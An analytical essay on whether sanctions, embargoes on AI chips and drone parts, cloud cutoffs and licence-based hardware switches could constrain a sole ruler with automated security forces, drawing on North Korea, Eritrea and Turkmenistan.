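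Travel bans and asset freezes on individuals are meant to make serving a dictator less attractive. A minister who wants a flat in London and a university place for a child has something to lose. A sole ruler with almost no ministers or generals would leave foreign governments few people to sanction. The United States is also using these measures less. *Sanctions Mid Year Update April 2026*, by the human rights organisation REDRESS, reports that in 2025 the country used its Global Magnitsky programme, which targets human rights abusers and corrupt officials, less than ever before. It also removed names at an unusually high rate without giving substantive explanations. Bartos, in *Sanctions at a Crossroads as U.S. Misuse Continues*, adds that the Trump administration has increasingly used targeted sanctions to benefit its allies.

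An international arrest warrant restricts where a ruler can go, but not very reliably. The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Omar al-Bashir, Sudan's president, in 2009. He kept travelling abroad for years, including to countries that had a duty to arrest him, and lost power only when his own generals overthrew him in 2019. The court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in 2023, and when he visited Mongolia the next year, Mongolia ignored its obligation to arrest him.

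Indictments can keep a ruler in power longer, because someone who expects to die in a foreign prison has less reason to accept exile. They matter most when another country is willing to use force. The American indictment of Maduro did not loosen his hold on Venezuela, but it gave the United States a legal justification for seizing him and a court to try him in.

### Countries that keep trading

A ruler under sanctions needs only a few trading partners. Researchers use the term "black knight" for a government that helps another country withstand sanctions. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions episodes with a black knight lasted more than 13 years on average, against less than six without one. This doesn't prove that black knights prolong sanctions, since a long dispute also gives a ruler more time to find one.

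Although Kiel Institute's *Effectiveness of sanctions* (2025) finds that developing countries and economies with one-sided exports are especially vulnerable to sanctions, oil exporters can withstand them most easily. The world oil market is so large that an exporter can usually sell what its old customers refuse, at a discount. Suppose a regime gets all its revenue from oil and has to accept 30 per cent less for it. In the budget above, its revenue would fall from 100 to 70, which would leave the human regime 10 short and the automated one with 25 to spare.

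The sanctions on Russia show how hard it is to close this gap. KSE reports that in 2025 governments sanctioned large Russian oil companies, some banks in third countries, and the "shadow fleet" of tankers that carry Russian oil outside Western controls. American measures that October caused major disruption in the Russian oil industry, partly because the world had more oil than it needed.

In 2026, the American and Israeli war against Iran led to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil passes. In mid-May, to limit the cost, the Trump administration temporarily allowed purchases of Russian and even Iranian oil, according to Peez. Oil is Iran's main export, so the United States was letting buyers pay a country it had begun bombing less than three months earlier. Governments will probably also ease sanctions on a sole ruler whose oil they need.

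Cooperation between the countries that impose sanctions is also getting worse. Peez describes a steep decline in coordination between the United States and the European Union, whose joint measures helped to bring Iran to a nuclear agreement in 2015. Sabatini and Isard (2025), in a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, recommend regular reviews that would include governments that share the same goals but have not imposed sanctions. Such reviews might help with countries that stay out because of the cost, but they would do little about a patron state that wants the ruler to survive.

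American financial sanctions have been powerful because most international payments pass through banks with American branches or are settled in dollars. Their heavy use has encouraged other countries to build payment systems that avoid both, and Peez expects this to weaken American influence gradually. Long sanctions may also drive trade away permanently. Research published by Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, found that trade usually recovers after sanctions that last six years or less, but shows little sign of recovering fully after longer ones. A ruler who survived a decade of sanctions might have found permanent alternative suppliers, and lifting the sanctions would then be a smaller reward for changing course.

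A black knight expects something in return for its help. If one country buys most of the ruler's oil and supplies most of the parts for the machines, it can demand low prices, military bases or obedience in foreign policy, and cut off the parts if the ruler refuses. Its government might restrain the ruler's behaviour abroad, but it would have little reason to care how the machines treated the population.

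Almost all of this evidence comes from large economies putting pressure on small ones. In the cases that Hufbauer and colleagues studied, the median sanctioning country or coalition had an economy about 105 times as large as its target's. Felbermayr and colleagues show that the United States alone has imposed almost half of the world's sanctions in most years. If a sole ruler took power there, other governments would have to organise sanctions against the world's largest economy without the country that usually leads such efforts. The ruler could also threaten to cut their banks off from the dollar, and many governments would probably keep trading.

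## How much control do foreign makers of chips and parts have?

A ruler who still has money under sanctions must find someone to sell the chips, batteries, motors and cameras that an automated force needs. How much a seller's refusal could hurt the regime would depend on how much it already owned and which country it ruled.

### What an automated force has to import

Very few companies sell the chips that train and run large AI models. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI, covers five main sellers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The first four are American and design chips but leave most of the manufacturing to other companies. TSMC of Taiwan makes the part that does the calculating. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that supply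 data fast enough to keep that part running. TSMC prints its finest circuits with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build.

A police drone's processor is closer to the one in a phone than to chips like these, and many companies sell phone-type processors by the million. Russia has kept building missiles and drones with ordinary Western microchips that traders in third countries send on, so many small chips would probably get through an embargo.

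China dominates the supply of the drone's other parts. It makes around nine-tenths of the world's rare-earth magnets, which small electric motors need, and roughly three-quarters of its lithium-ion battery cells.

| Part | Where most of it comes from | What a regime under embargo might use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI chips | American designs, made in Taiwan | Huawei's weaker chips, older chips, smuggled ones |
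| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea and the United States | Slower kinds of memory |
| Small on-board processors | Many countries | Ordinary consumer electronics |
| Batteries | China | South Korean or Japanese cells, or cells from electric bicycles |
| Motors and magnets | China | Home-made motors, but the magnets are hard to replace |
| Thermal cameras | China, the United States and Europe | Ordinary cameras, which see little at night |

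China has already used this power. In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which had sold drones to Taiwan's fire service. Skydio bought its batteries from China and had to ration them to one per drone while it looked for another supplier. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for several rare-earth metals and their magnets. Within weeks, some car factories in the United States and Europe had stopped production because they had no magnets.

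### Which rulers an embargo could reach

A sole ruler of the United States would start with a large stock of compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the country hosts about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance, against 15 per cent for China. Foreign governments could seize American companies' data centres in their own countries, but that would leave most of the stock untouched. Taiwan could order TSMC to stop delivering chips, but it would be very unlikely to risk it because it relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion.

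China is better placed to put pressure on Washington. Each country makes something the other needs, and in 2025 they effectively traded Nvidia's chips for vital Chinese materials. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that the United States had to let Nvidia resume sales to China to restart shipments of those materials.

A sole ruler of China would have the opposite problem, with plenty of drone parts but too few good chips. The ruler of a small country would have to import both, and could not rely on China for the chips. Shilov (2026) reported in September, in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because Chinese customers want more than it can make.

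The ruler of a small country may not need many chips. Suppose a country of ten million people has 100,000 street cameras, and one H100, a 2022 Nvidia chip that researchers use as a yardstick, can analyse 100 feeds at a time. The police would need 1,000 chips. By Epoch AI's count, the world's stock equals more than 15 million H100s, so the police would need less than one chip in 15,000. The servers would fit in a lorry or two. Customs officers who can spot an order large enough to train a frontier model could easily miss an order this small.

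The ruler could also use worse hardware. Fortune (2025) describes "distributed AI", which links spare chips in homes, offices and crypto-mining servers into one network. Such a network is slower than a data centre but harder to disable, and the ruler could build one by confiscating gaming computers.

### How long the old chips would last

An embargo stops new chips from arriving but doesn't affect the chips already installed. A regime that only wants to run trained models can do a lot with the chips it has.

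As a rule of thumb, training a model takes about six calculations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, and running it takes about two for every token it reads or writes. Training therefore takes about as much computation as having the model read three times as many tokens as it was trained on. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. Suppose the secret police in the country of ten million want it to read everybody's messages, and each person sends 100 a day of 50 tokens each. The model would read 50 billion tokens a day and take about two and a half years to use as much computation as its training did. If the training took two months, the police would need about a fifteenth as many chips as Moonshot did. In practice they would need more than that, because models usually run less efficiently than they train, but still far fewer than Moonshot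 used.

Chips eventually fail. If a share f of them fails each year, and rivals multiply their compute by g each year, then after t years

chips still working = (1 − f)ᵗ

compute relative to rivals = ((1 − f) ÷ g)ᵗ

where the second figure is a fraction of the regime's relative position on the day the embargo began. With 9 per cent of chips failing each year, the formulas give:

| Years under embargo | Chips still working | Relative position if rivals grow 2.5 times a year | If they grow 3 times a year |
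|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 36% | 30% |
| 2 | 83% | 13% | 9% |
| 3 | 75% | 5% | 3% |
| 5 | 62% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The regime falls behind mainly because its rivals grow. Even with no failures, it would be down to 4 per cent if its rivals tripled each year for three years. Recent growth has been about this fast. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. The size of the largest single data centre has grown faster, according to Epoch AI, doubling every seven months since August 2024, or growing about 3.3 times a year.

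The failure rate is much less certain. Shilov reached the figure of 9 per cent by taking the interruptions in 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips and scaling them up to a year. Chip faults caused 148 of the interruptions and memory faults 72. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a later Meta run on about 32,000 chips. Faulty chips or their memory caused just under a third of these. With the usual eight chips to a server, that comes to about 3 per cent of chips a year, which would leave 86 per cent working after five years. An interruption does not always destroy a chip, so permanent losses could be lower.

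Older machines have lasted reasonably well. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses the records of 19,319 graphics chips in Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. About 22 per cent of the chips had a serious fault at some point. Cooling made a great difference, and Goedecke points out in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that more than 90 per cent of the best-cooled chips survived for six years.

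Some estimates of a chip's useful life are much shorter. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts it at one to three years for AI chips, relying partly on a quotation from an unnamed Google architect. Goedecke traces that quotation to an anonymous investor's post, apparently of a paid interview, and notes that Google has described running its own AI chips at full load for eight years. A cloud company that can install newer chips may find a three-year-old one no longer worth the electricity, but a ruler who can't buy newer ones will keep using it.

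Repairs are a bigger worry for an isolated ruler. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience that hardware failed at a rate of 2 to 5 per cent a month, and that the manufacturer had to repair many of these failures. An embargo could keep out the manufacturer's engineers and spare parts. If 2 per cent failed each month and nobody fixed anything, only 30 per cent of the hardware would still work after five years. The regime's own engineers could keep more of it running by taking parts from dead servers, which is another reason the ruler would have to keep them happy.

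Even a shrinking stock of chips could do more work each year. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of ability has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Some of that fall came from better chips, which an embargo would withhold, but some came from better software, which a regime could get by downloading new open-weight models. If software alone halved the computation each task needed every year, the 62 per cent of chips left after five years would do about 20 times as much work as the full stock did at the start. Domestic opponents would be under the same embargo, so the ruler's advantage over them need not shrink. An embargo on AI chips could therefore end a ruler's hope of matching foreign powers long before it weakened the ruler's control at home.

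Drones wear out much faster than data centres. A drone battery lasts for perhaps 500 charges, so a patrol drone that uses three charges a day needs a new battery about every five and a half months. A thousand of these drones would use nearly 2,200 batteries a year. Lithium batteries also lose capacity in storage, so a ruler couldn't buy ten years' supply in advance, though the police could take cells from electric bicycles and power tools for a while. A Chinese ban on drone parts would therefore probably hurt a small country with automated police sooner than an American ban on chips would. But China has supplied Myanmar's junta with drones throughout its war, and nothing suggests that it would cut off a friendly ruler to protect the population.

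### What American controls have done to China

The longest test of an embargo on AI chips began in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making machines to China. China still makes far fewer AI chips than it wants, and they are much worse than Nvidia's. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the computing performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping four years earlier, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output that year should be equivalent to 23 million H100s, about 26 times as much.

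Memory is Huawei's main constraint. Many of its earlier chips contained calculating parts from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, which Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 still rely on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and that the stockpile will run out during the year. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until the end of 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories could supply it in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

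Satellite pictures of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, show the same shortage. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, identified the cooling units on the roofs, worked out how much heat they could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the chips inside could use. They then used Epoch AI's own estimates of Huawei's chip sales to judge which chips the buildings held. They estimated that Horinger has the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips, with a 90 per cent range from 36,000 to 141,000. That makes it one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

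Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by February 2028, 1.7 times its size in August 2026. If the record for the largest data centre keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow almost sixfold over the same 18 months. China has enough electricity and land for faster growth, but the embargo has kept it behind in frontier AI. The embargo has not denied the government the means to watch its own people. At a rough guess of 100 camera feeds per chip, Horinger could already analyse feeds from eight million cameras.

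Chinese companies have found it easier to run models on Huawei's chips than to train them. SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek still ran most of its models' work on Western hardware and that using Huawei's chips had delayed the training of its next model. But in December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Training is moving to Chinese chips more slowly, partly because Epoch AI describes their software as bug-prone and poorly documented. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. A decade of export controls would probably leave China with a complete chip industry of its own.

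The US government has applied the controls inconsistently. In January 2026 it went from presuming it would refuse licences to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 to judging each application separately, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. CFR calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself before 2028 or 2029. Chip companies want to sell to China, and presidents want things from China, so a future embargo on a sole ruler would come under the same pressures.

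Chinese companies have also obtained computing power outside China. Quartz (2026) describes a possible gap in the rules through which their subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At the end of May the Commerce Department said that such sales had always needed a licence, but it was reluctant to order anyone to switch off chips already in place. It let legitimate data-centre operators keep using and servicing their existing chips until further notice (Holland & Knight, 2026).

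Renting advanced chips was simpler for a Chinese developer than buying them, because it could pay a foreign data centre to run its software on chips that never entered China. A new American rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls says it will stop companies from getting round the restrictions this way (BIS 2026). Sellers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have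 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face export restrictions.

It is too early to say how well the rule works. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double, to a year or more, if it loses all its foreign data centres. To enforce the rule, the American government has to know who cloud companies' customers are, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that it can't know this unless the companies have to check and report it.

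The rule also applies only above 12 million units of processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800, so a data centre could offer the equivalent of about 760 H100s without reaching the limit. A developer training frontier models could do little with that, but it is nearly enough to run a small dictatorship's street cameras, and the state could rent the rest from a second, unconnected data centre.

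### Cutting off a rented service

A regime that owns its chips can keep using them until they wear out, but one that rents computing power can lose its AI as soon as the cloud company closes its account, which takes minutes. Anthropic, by contrast, could not shut down the models it had already delivered to the Pentagon.

In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after the Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on the company's servers. But the recordings had reportedly left Microsoft's European servers within days of the Guardian's story, more than a month before the cut-off. A cloud company that investigates before acting gives the customer time to copy its data, and other companies may be willing to take over the work.

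A ruler who expected foreign companies to cut off cloud service could rent their servers only for unimportant tasks, or keep spare servers at home for the police. A cutoff would work best against a ruler who seized power suddenly and inherited government systems that already ran on a foreign company's servers.

### Chips that need permission to run

Engineers could build a similar power into chips that a regime owns. Location checks are the simpler version. A computer at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the message and reply take 10 milliseconds to go there and back, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. Such checks could reveal that chips sold to Malaysia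 had moved to another continent, but they would be much less useful for detecting a short move across a border.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a more powerful system, which they call flexHEG.

1. The manufacturer seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, through which everything entering or leaving the chip must pass.
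2. The second processor holds a set of rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs or a list of permitted locations.
3. To run certain kinds of work, or any work at all, the chip needs a licence in the form of a cryptographic signature from an outside authority. Each licence expires after a fixed time.
4. If somebody tries to open the case, the device wipes its secret keys and can burn out tiny fuses that ruin the chip.

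If chips need a licence that expires, their foreign maker can shut them off by not renewing it. A ruler could easily block a "stop" signal by disconnecting the data centre from the internet, but couldn't forge a new licence. Under an ordinary embargo, with 9 per cent of chips failing each year, a regime would still have 98 per cent of its chips working after three months. If every chip also needed a new licence every three months and the maker stopped issuing them, none would still work by then.

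FlexHEG doesn't yet exist in complete form. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect the best ones to take several years to develop. A case that resists a government's laboratories is also far harder to build than one that resists thieves. The system can't detect users' intentions. Searching street-camera footage for a missing child takes the same computation as searching it for a dissident, so the authority would have to decide whom to trust instead of relying on the chip to detect repression.

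Chips without the mechanism would remain in use for years. If all new chips had it from tomorrow and the world's compute grew 2.5-fold each year, the old chips would still make up about 6 per cent of the total after three years. That might be too little to compete at the frontier, but it is far more than any police force needs.

### Who would hold the switch?

Petrie and colleagues deliberately leave open who would have control. It could be the chip's owner, one government or a group of governments, and the rule for issuing licences would determine whom the system could stop.

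| Who must sign the licence | What it takes to shut a regime down | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | Outsiders can't do it | No check on a ruler who owns the chips |
| One government | That government refuses | It can coerce every other buyer |
| Any one of several governments | All of them refuse | A single patron state can keep the regime running |
| A majority of several governments | Enough refuse to prevent a majority | Large blocs can bargain over who gets cut off |
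| All of several governments | One refuses | Any member can shut down anybody's chips |

A switch controlled only by Washington might restrain a dictator in a small country. It would also let an American president threaten hospitals and banks in allied countries, and a sole ruler of the United States would take it over. A ruler who controlled the licences could also turn off the chips of every rival developer at home without sending drones. Petrie and colleagues recognise these risks and suggest requiring several major states to approve any rule. That would make the switch harder for one ruler to misuse, but also harder to use against a dictator with a powerful ally.

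Another proposal is a kind of bill of rights for chip owners, a set of basic uses that would keep working without a licence. These could include running approved models, or running anything on a cluster of chips too small to be very dangerous. This would protect a hospital if a foreign government arbitrarily withdrew its licence. But a cluster too small to threaten the world could still be large enough to police a small country, so the exemption would also protect that country's secret police.

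Any government might refuse to buy chips that foreigners could switch off, even one with no plans for repression. In July 2025, after American legislators had proposed compulsory location checks for chips, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip it sold in China, contained a back door. Nvidia denied it, but the authorities still discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. A would-be sole ruler would object even more strongly, because the point of an automated force is that nobody else can block the ruler's orders.

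For now such buyers have few alternatives, because Huawei is selling its chips at home. Once Huawei has chips to spare, it will be able to use every restriction on American chips as a selling point. China could also leave any agreement by making chips without the mechanism. Petrie and colleagues concede that this is true of every country that can produce its own chips. The United States could do the same if it had the factories to replace TSMC's.

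## What do isolated dictatorships show about the limits of outside pressure?

Embargoes on chips and parts would leave an automated regime poorer and more isolated than its ruler wanted, but some dictators have accepted those conditions for decades. The rulers of North Korea, Eritrea and Turkmenistan rely on people rather than machines, so these countries are only a partial guide to what outsiders could do to a future sole ruler. Data on how other dictatorships ended help show how unusual the three are.

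### How personalist regimes end

The most widely used data come from the political scientists Geddes, Wright and Frantz, whose *New Data Set* (2014) covers 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. Their researchers decide which regimes are personalist by answering factual questions, such as who runs the security services and whether the ruler has had other officers killed or jailed. A personalist ruler can be a soldier or a civilian. A regime lasts as long as the same group keeps power under the same basic rules, so the Somoza family's rule in Nicaragua counts as one regime even though the leader changed.

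The median personalist and military regimes each lasted eight years, compared with 14 years for autocracies as a whole. These figures don't prove that concentrating power shortens a regime's life, because Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) found in *Why Dictatorships Fall* that military-led regimes last longer when one person dominates them.

More than 80 per cent of the personalist regimes that fell did so through a coup, an uprising, an insurgency or an invasion. Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014), in *Military Rule*, put the share above 90 per cent, using the same data. Foreign armies rarely brought down these regimes alone. The 2014 data paper lists only three autocracies of any kind that collapsed through foreign occupation: the Dominican Republic in 1965, Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003. That list leaves out cases in which foreign troops joined domestic opponents, as Tanzania's did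 in Uganda.

Personalist rulers have good reason to hold on to power. After losing it, 69 per cent went into exile, went to prison or died, compared with 37 per cent of leaders from dominant-party regimes. An offer to end sanctions therefore gives such a ruler little reason to leave. Geddes and colleagues suggest that a foreign government would probably have to offer safe exile too.

QoG's *Regime Failure*, a guide to this data set, lists coups, uprisings and invasions among the ways a regime can end, but not a ruler's natural death. Measuring how often rulers die in office therefore requires tracking rulers rather than regimes. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz 2022) does this for non-monarch autocrats in power between 1992 and 2019. The shares below are for personalist rulers who had been in power for at least 20 years.

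| How the ruler left | Share | What it required of enforcers |
|---|---|---|
| Died in office | 40% | Nothing |
| Mass protest | 20% | Security forces that stood aside or changed sides |
| Civil war | 13% | Often desertion, as well as strong rebels |
| Coup | Under 10% | Officers willing to plot |

Foreign occupation removed few of the others. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz point out that when protests succeed, it is usually because the security forces refuse to protect the leader or step in to remove him. The share of autocrats ousted by such revolts rose from 4 per cent during the Cold War to 12 per cent afterwards, while coups declined, according to Good Authority. Automated force would block both revolts and coups. A ruler could still die in office, but Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found in earlier work that most regimes survive this.

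### North Korea

Other countries have put North Korea under heavy pressure short of war. The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions in 2006, after the country's first nuclear test. In 2016 and 2017 the Council banned its exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, limited its oil imports, and told other countries to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019.

These measures cost the regime a great deal of legal income. Trade with China exceeded $6.5 billion in 2013 but fell sharply from 2018, once governments enforced the sanctions strictly, according to a July 2026 report on the Thai news site RYT9. Trade has since partly recovered. AsiaOne's *Busy bridge traffic shows importance of Chinese trade to North Korea* (2026) gives $2.74 billion for 2025 and $2.53 billion for the first ten months of 2026. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about $3 billion, less than half the 2013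 figure.

China accounts for 96 to 98 per cent of North Korea's foreign trade, according to a researcher at a South Korean state institute quoted in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. China could probably do more damage to the regime than any other country, but it is supporting it instead. Xi Jinping made a state visit to Pyongyang in June 2026, when trade was at a nine-year high (Ji, 2026, *Tungsten and eyelashes*). Trade reached $299 million in September (Sokolin, 2026, *North Korea-China trade soared to $300M last month ahead of bridge opening*), and in October the two countries opened a large road bridge that had stood idle for 12 years.

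Some of this trade is legal. RYT9 notes that North Korea has greatly increased its exports of tungsten, which UN sanctions don't cover. Other trade probably violates sanctions. *North Korean trade with China rises 3.7% in August* (Sokolin and Hou, 2026) found that China's own published figures included goods that were likely under sanctions, which suggests that China has little fear of being punished for buying them.

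North Korea buys far more from China than it sells. In the first ten months of 2026 it imported nearly $2 billion worth of goods and officially exported little more than $500 million worth, mostly wigs, false eyelashes and minerals. It has to cover the difference, about $1.4 billion, with money from other sources.

Theft is one source of income that trade sanctions don't block. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that North Korean hackers stole about $2 billion of it in 2025. About $1.5 billion of that came from one attack in February on the exchange Bybit, which the FBI blamed on North Korea. The regime can't spend all of this, because money launderers take a share and exchanges freeze some of the funds, but the amount stolen is several times what the country earns from legal exports to China. A ruler with better AI for hacking could expect to steal more.

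North Korea also earns money from workers abroad. UN investigators reported in 2024 that more than 100,000 North Koreans were still working in about 40 countries, years after the deadline for sending them home. They also estimated that North Korean programmers, many of whom use false identities to get remote jobs with Western companies, earn between $250 million and $600 million a year. The state takes most of these workers' pay.

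Russia's war in Ukraine also gave North Korea a market for weapons and soldiers. It has supplied Russia with millions of artillery shells as well as ballistic missiles, and in autumn 2024 it sent about 11,000 soldiers to help drive Ukrainian troops out of the Kursk region. It sent more in 2025. In return it has received oil, food, air-defence equipment and probably a lot of money. Russia also used its veto in March 2024 to end the work of the UN experts who monitored the sanctions, although it had voted for those sanctions. Still, Russia has not replaced China. A road bridge to Russia that opened in September 2026 carries only a handful of vehicles, AsiaOne reports.

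The regime has also survived two periods in which it could buy very little from anyone. The first was the famine of the mid-1990s, which followed the loss of cheap Soviet supplies and a series of floods. Estimates of the death toll vary widely, but many researchers put it between 600,000 and a million, in a country of about 22 million. Kim Jong Il, then the ruler, gave priority to the army and the capital. Elsewhere, people who could no longer live on state rations turned to illegal markets, which officials largely tolerated. The United States, South Korea and Japan, all adversaries, also sent large amounts of food, and at its height the UN's World Food Programme was feeding about a third of the population. The donors mainly wanted to save lives, but they also feared what might follow if a heavily armed state collapsed.

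The regime imposed the second period on itself when it closed its borders in January 2020 to keep out the coronavirus. Official trade with China fell from $2.79 billion in 2019 to about $320 million in 2021, a drop of almost 90 percent and larger than any that sanctions had caused. Kim Jong Un kept control throughout, though China is thought to have continued pipeline deliveries of crude oil, which its customs figures leave out.

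Outside pressure has changed how North Korea earns money more than how it is governed. It has kept the country poor but hasn't stopped the nuclear programme. South Korea's central bank reports a much weaker currency and surging inflation in recent years. Kim has still kept paying the people whose support he needs, and his neighbours prefer him to chaos. China doesn't want refugees or an American ally on its border, and South Koreans worry about the cost of absorbing a much poorer country.

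### Eritrea

Isaias Afwerki led the guerrilla army that won Eritrea's independence from Ethiopia. He has ruled since 1991 and has never held a national election. He is 80, and long-serving personalist rulers like him most often leave office by dying.

Ethiopia's army once had a chance to remove Eritrea's president, Isaias Afwerki. The two countries went to war over their border in 1998, and in May 2000 Ethiopian troops broke through and occupied a large part of western Eritrea. They then stopped, and the two governments signed a ceasefire. Ethiopia's prime minister, Meles Zenawi, had got most of what he wanted and chose not to take on the burden of conquering the capital.

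In December 2009 the Security Council imposed an arms embargo on Eritrea and provided for travel bans and asset freezes, because it believed that Eritrea was arming Islamist rebels in Somalia and because Eritrea refused to settle a border dispute with Djibouti. Two years later some African governments wanted to cut the regime's income by banning investment in its mines and outlawing the tax it collects from emigrants. The Council only asked governments to make sure that mining companies were careful about where their money went. It also condemned the use of the tax to destabilise other countries.

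The government therefore kept earning money from mining. The Bisha mine began producing gold in early 2011, little more than a year into the sanctions. Nevsun, a Canadian company, owned 60 per cent and the Eritrean state 40 per cent, and the mine brought the government hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2018 Nevsun agreed to a takeover by Zijin, a Chinese company. The regime also leased a base at the port of Assab to the United Arab Emirates, which used it from 2015 for its war in Yemen.

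Eritrea's army and civil service cost very little to run. National service lasts 18 months by law, but since the war with Ethiopia the government has kept conscripts for years, often decades, as soldiers, builders, teachers and clerks. It pays them barely enough to live on. Sanctions threaten most dictators by leaving their enforcers unpaid, but President Isaias Afwerki needs little money to pay his. Eritrea thus resembles the automated regime in the earlier budget, which could lose more than half its revenue before it ran short of money.

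Unlike machines, conscripts can flee, and many in Eritrea have. More than half a million Eritreans, from a country of perhaps three and a half million, live abroad as refugees or asylum seekers. This has probably made Isaias safer, because the young people who leave are the ones most likely to rebel, and many of them send money home. The government also demands 2 per cent of emigrants' income, and refuses passports and other documents to those who don't pay. Open revolt has been rare. In January 2013 about a hundred soldiers occupied the information ministry and had a presenter call on television for the release of political prisoners. The rest of the army didn't join them, and the mutiny ended within a day.

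The sanctions on Eritrea may have had some effect abroad. UN monitors later found no evidence that it was still supporting the Somali rebels, and the Security Council lifted the sanctions in November 2018, a few months after Eritrea made peace with Ethiopia. At home, the government had used the unresolved conflict with Ethiopia to justify indefinite conscription, but conscription continued after the peace.

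The United States imposed its own sanctions on Eritrea in November 2021 because Eritrean troops were fighting in Ethiopia's Tigray region, where they were accused of atrocities. The sanctions covered the army, the ruling party, the state-owned Red Sea Trading Corporation and Hagos Ghebrehiwet, a senior financial official. Washington lifted them on 18 September 2026. According to AFP's *US lifts sanctions on Eritrea, with eye on Red Sea* (2026), it wanted to "advance US regional interests" in a country on an important shipping route. Getachew (2026), in *US lifts sanctions targeting Eritrea's ruling party and the military*, reports that Eritrea's information minister complained that the sanctions had done considerable damage.

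Neither set of sanctions was meant to change how Isaias governs. Johar (2026), in *Washington's Eritrea Reset*, says they concerned the crises in Somalia and Tigray. *The US government was wrong*, by CSW, a group that campaigns for religious freedom, argues that the regime deserved sanctions anyway. Eritrea therefore shows that foreign governments seldom try hard to free another country's people, but it is weaker evidence that they would fail if they tried.

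Easing outside pressure might endanger Isaias more than the pressure did. In *Eritrea's Coming Crisis*, Woldegiorgis (2026) expects ordinary Eritreans to gain little from the end of American sanctions, but thinks the elite around Isaias may start to compete for power. A ruler without an elite would not face that danger.

### Turkmenistan

Turkmenistan, a desert country on the Caspian Sea, has some of the largest gas reserves in the world and one of its most closed governments. Outsiders have hardly tried to change it. About the most they have done is hold up a cooperation agreement that the European Union signed with the country in 1998. The European Parliament has withheld its approval for more than two decades, largely over human rights.

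Neutrality is one reason. In 1995 the UN General Assembly recognised Turkmenistan as permanently neutral, which means it joins no military alliances and hosts no foreign bases. Its rulers threaten no other country, and no great power has to worry that a rival will gain an ally there. After 2001 the United States valued the right to fly supplies over the country to Afghanistan. In December 2025 Vladimir Putin, Turkey's president Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Iran's president Masoud Pezeshkian came to the capital, Ashgabat, to celebrate 30 years of neutrality.

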